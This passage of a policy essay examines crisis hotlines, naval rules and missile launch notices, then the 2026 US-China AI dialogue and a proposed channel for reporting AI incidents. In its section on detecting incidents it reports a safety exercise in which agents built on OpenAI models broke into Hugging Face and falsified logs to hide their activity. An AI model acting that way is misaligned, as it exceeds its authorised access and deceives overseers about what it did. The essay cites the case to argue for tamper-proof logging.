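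If a greedy rival is as likely as a security seeker to give the same explanation, suspicion stays at 69%. Silence also becomes informative once a channel exists. Suppose a security seeker would send a good explanation 80% of the time and a greedy rival 20%. Hearing nothing then raises suspicion from 69% to 90%. A broken channel is therefore dangerous, because a lost message looks the same as a refusal to explain.

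### Hotlines, rules at sea and launch notices

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct hotline. It used a pair of teleprinters, which gave each side time to translate and think, and operators tested it around the clock. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders could have seen the aircraft but not known their orders.

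The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 deals with more ordinary dangers. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and sometimes bumping each other for years. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and forbade them to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. These rules make a captain who is showing restraint less likely to look aggressive. Officers from both navies also meet every year to review the past year's incidents. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, the meetings turn private observations into shared ones, since each navy learns what the other thought it saw.

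Launch notices warn a rival before a missile is fired. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile test, including the launch and impact areas. The notices go through permanently staffed centres in the two capitals. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending them. China gave the United States advance notice before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Like notices of military exercises, launch notices take little effort to send and are easy to check.

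None of the three depends on trusting the other side's aims, which partly explains why they outlasted several bad periods in relations. They also reveal very little that a rival could use. A government copying them for AI would need all three, because with only a hotline, leaders would have to explain incidents that rules or advance notice might have prevented.

### How warnings fail to arrive

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw what looked like a missile fired from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the Russians could see that the rocket was not heading for their territory.

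Norway had told Russian officials about the launch weeks earlier, as it was supposed to, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to responding. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where their officers would share warning data, but they never opened it.

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but Chinese officials have often declined to use it when relations were worst. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, complained in 2021 that such hotlines rang endlessly in empty rooms. China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd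 Austin. His ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

China has reasons to refuse these calls. Some Chinese strategists think that reliable crisis channels make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, which China would prefer to discourage. Refusing a call is also a way to protest. A channel is therefore unlikely to survive a crisis if answering it counts as a political favour. Even an answered call might not have helped in the balloon incident. China had already said publicly that the balloon was a civilian airship blown off course, and American officials did not believe it. China would have given the same explanation if the balloon had been spying.

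Contact between the American and Chinese militaries has improved lately. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and a second group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The two militaries were also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents but had not finished it, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

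### The American and Chinese talks on AI

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round under Biden, but in November 2024 he and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

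Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials expected such talks to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That expectation may have made the talks easier to defend in Washington, but it also gave Chinese negotiators a reason to say less.

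#### The September agreement

The two governments give different dates for their first AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry counts a session during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American government scheduled the inaugural talks for November. The governments also use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while Chinese ministries still call it AI.

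They do agree on the substance. On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, China's foreign ministry said the two countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* adds that the dialogue is part of the existing trade talks, under Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On 29 September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors.

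Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reports that a social media account run by China's state broadcaster listed what the China-US AI dialogue in November should settle. It said the two sides needed to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report. This is a good list, and it came from China, which has often left American calls unanswered.

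#### Bessent's speech and the November round

Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

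Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control". If the two leaders meant different things, their unwritten understanding could itself cause a misunderstanding later.

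UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the AI dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether the round took place.

Placing the channel under the trade talks means that a quarrel about tariffs or chips could interrupt incident warnings too, because trade officials meet on a schedule and bargain over many things at once. But the arrangement did produce an agreement in principle, which the Geneva talks had not.

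### Designing a channel for AI incidents

#### Finding out at home

A government can warn a rival about an AI incident only if it knows the incident happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that the United States and China would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. The companies may not know about an incident either, because AI agents can hide what they do. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. If agents did the same to a Chinese government network, Beijing might discover the intrusion before the developer did.

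Reporting duties therefore have to include a duty to look for incidents. Developers could keep logs where their agents cannot alter them, and give every agent a traceable identity so that the victim of an intrusion can ask who is responsible. Companies will also report sooner if the law punishes concealment more heavily than the accident itself.

#### What to report, and how fast

The experts VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds for a warning. Triolo would include any case in which an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to systems in the other country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly be reported to both leaders. These suggestions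 can be combined into a single scale. The deadlines below are illustrative and run from the moment of discovery.

| Incident | First notice | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a network in the other country without causing known harm | Within 24 hours | Technical staff |
| An agent causes serious harm there, or its operator cannot stop it | Within an hour | Technical staff and the officials who would decide on a response |
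| An incident touches nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure | At once | Both leaders |

The side that had the incident should send a first notice even if it cannot yet explain the cause. The notice can include which systems are affected, whether the incident is still going on, and when the next message will come. A fuller account could follow within three days and a final one within a month. Deadlines matter because an explanation that arrives after the other side has retaliated can only help repair the damage.

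Reporting small incidents also helps because a government that has seen many harmless accidents will find the next one easier to believe. In the running example, if the injured government learned that restraint looks hostile 20% of the time rather than 5%, one hostile-looking event would raise its suspicion to only 36%, the same as after a good explanation. But too low a reporting threshold would overwhelm staff with trivial reports, and a high accident rate also makes it easier for a real attacker to pass off an attack as an accident.

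#### People and authentication

Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. They should be on duty at all hours and have authority to acknowledge a warning without asking a minister, so that answering is routine even during a political dispute. The Norwegian rocket incident suggests that the two governments should also regularly send practice warnings and check that they reach the people who watch the networks, since a reply from the foreign ministry is little evidence that they did.

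AI also makes warnings easier to forge. A convincing voice or video no longer proves identity, and an agent that falsifies logs might falsify messages too. The two sides could exchange encryption keys in person, as the operators of the 1963 hotline did through their embassies, and confirm every serious warning over a second link. AI systems that might be the subject of a warning should not have access to either link.

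#### Evidence that a liar would avoid sending

A greedy government could attack and then call it an accident, so the most useful evidence is information that an attacker would lose something by revealing. The sender could list the network addresses its agents used, explain how they got in, and announce exactly when it will shut the agents down. The recipient can check all of this on its own systems. An attacker that disclosed this much would lose its access to the network, while a security seeker would give up little. The developer could also hand over hashes of its logs as soon as it discovers the incident, so that it cannot rewrite them later without being detected.

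The recipient should keep defending itself in the meantime, and the agreement should include this, because an attacker could otherwise use a false warning to gain time. Repeated incidents also raise suspicion, even when each is explained. If each incident comes with an explanation four times as likely from a security seeker, suspicion still rises from 10% to 36% after the first incident, 74% after the second and 93% after the third, provided that the incidents are independent. This limits how often a government can use false excuses, but it also casts suspicion on an honest government with careless developers, so a follow-up report should also show what the developer has changed to prevent a repeat.

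Both sides will worry that a report could expose weaknesses in their systems. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A report can leave out a model's weights and the details of flaws unrelated to the incident. The two sides could also agree not to use what they learn for trade complaints or prosecutions, though neither could easily check that the other kept this promise.

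The hardest decision is whether to report an accidental intrusion that the rival has not noticed. Reporting it is unusually good evidence of limited aims, because an attacker would almost never reveal a successful break-in. If a state that only wants security would report the intrusion 80% of the time and a greedy state 2% of the time, a report would lower the rival's estimate that the state is greedy from 10% to about 0.3%. The rival may never find out if the state stays silent, but if it discovered the intrusion weeks later, the same accident would look much more like an attack.
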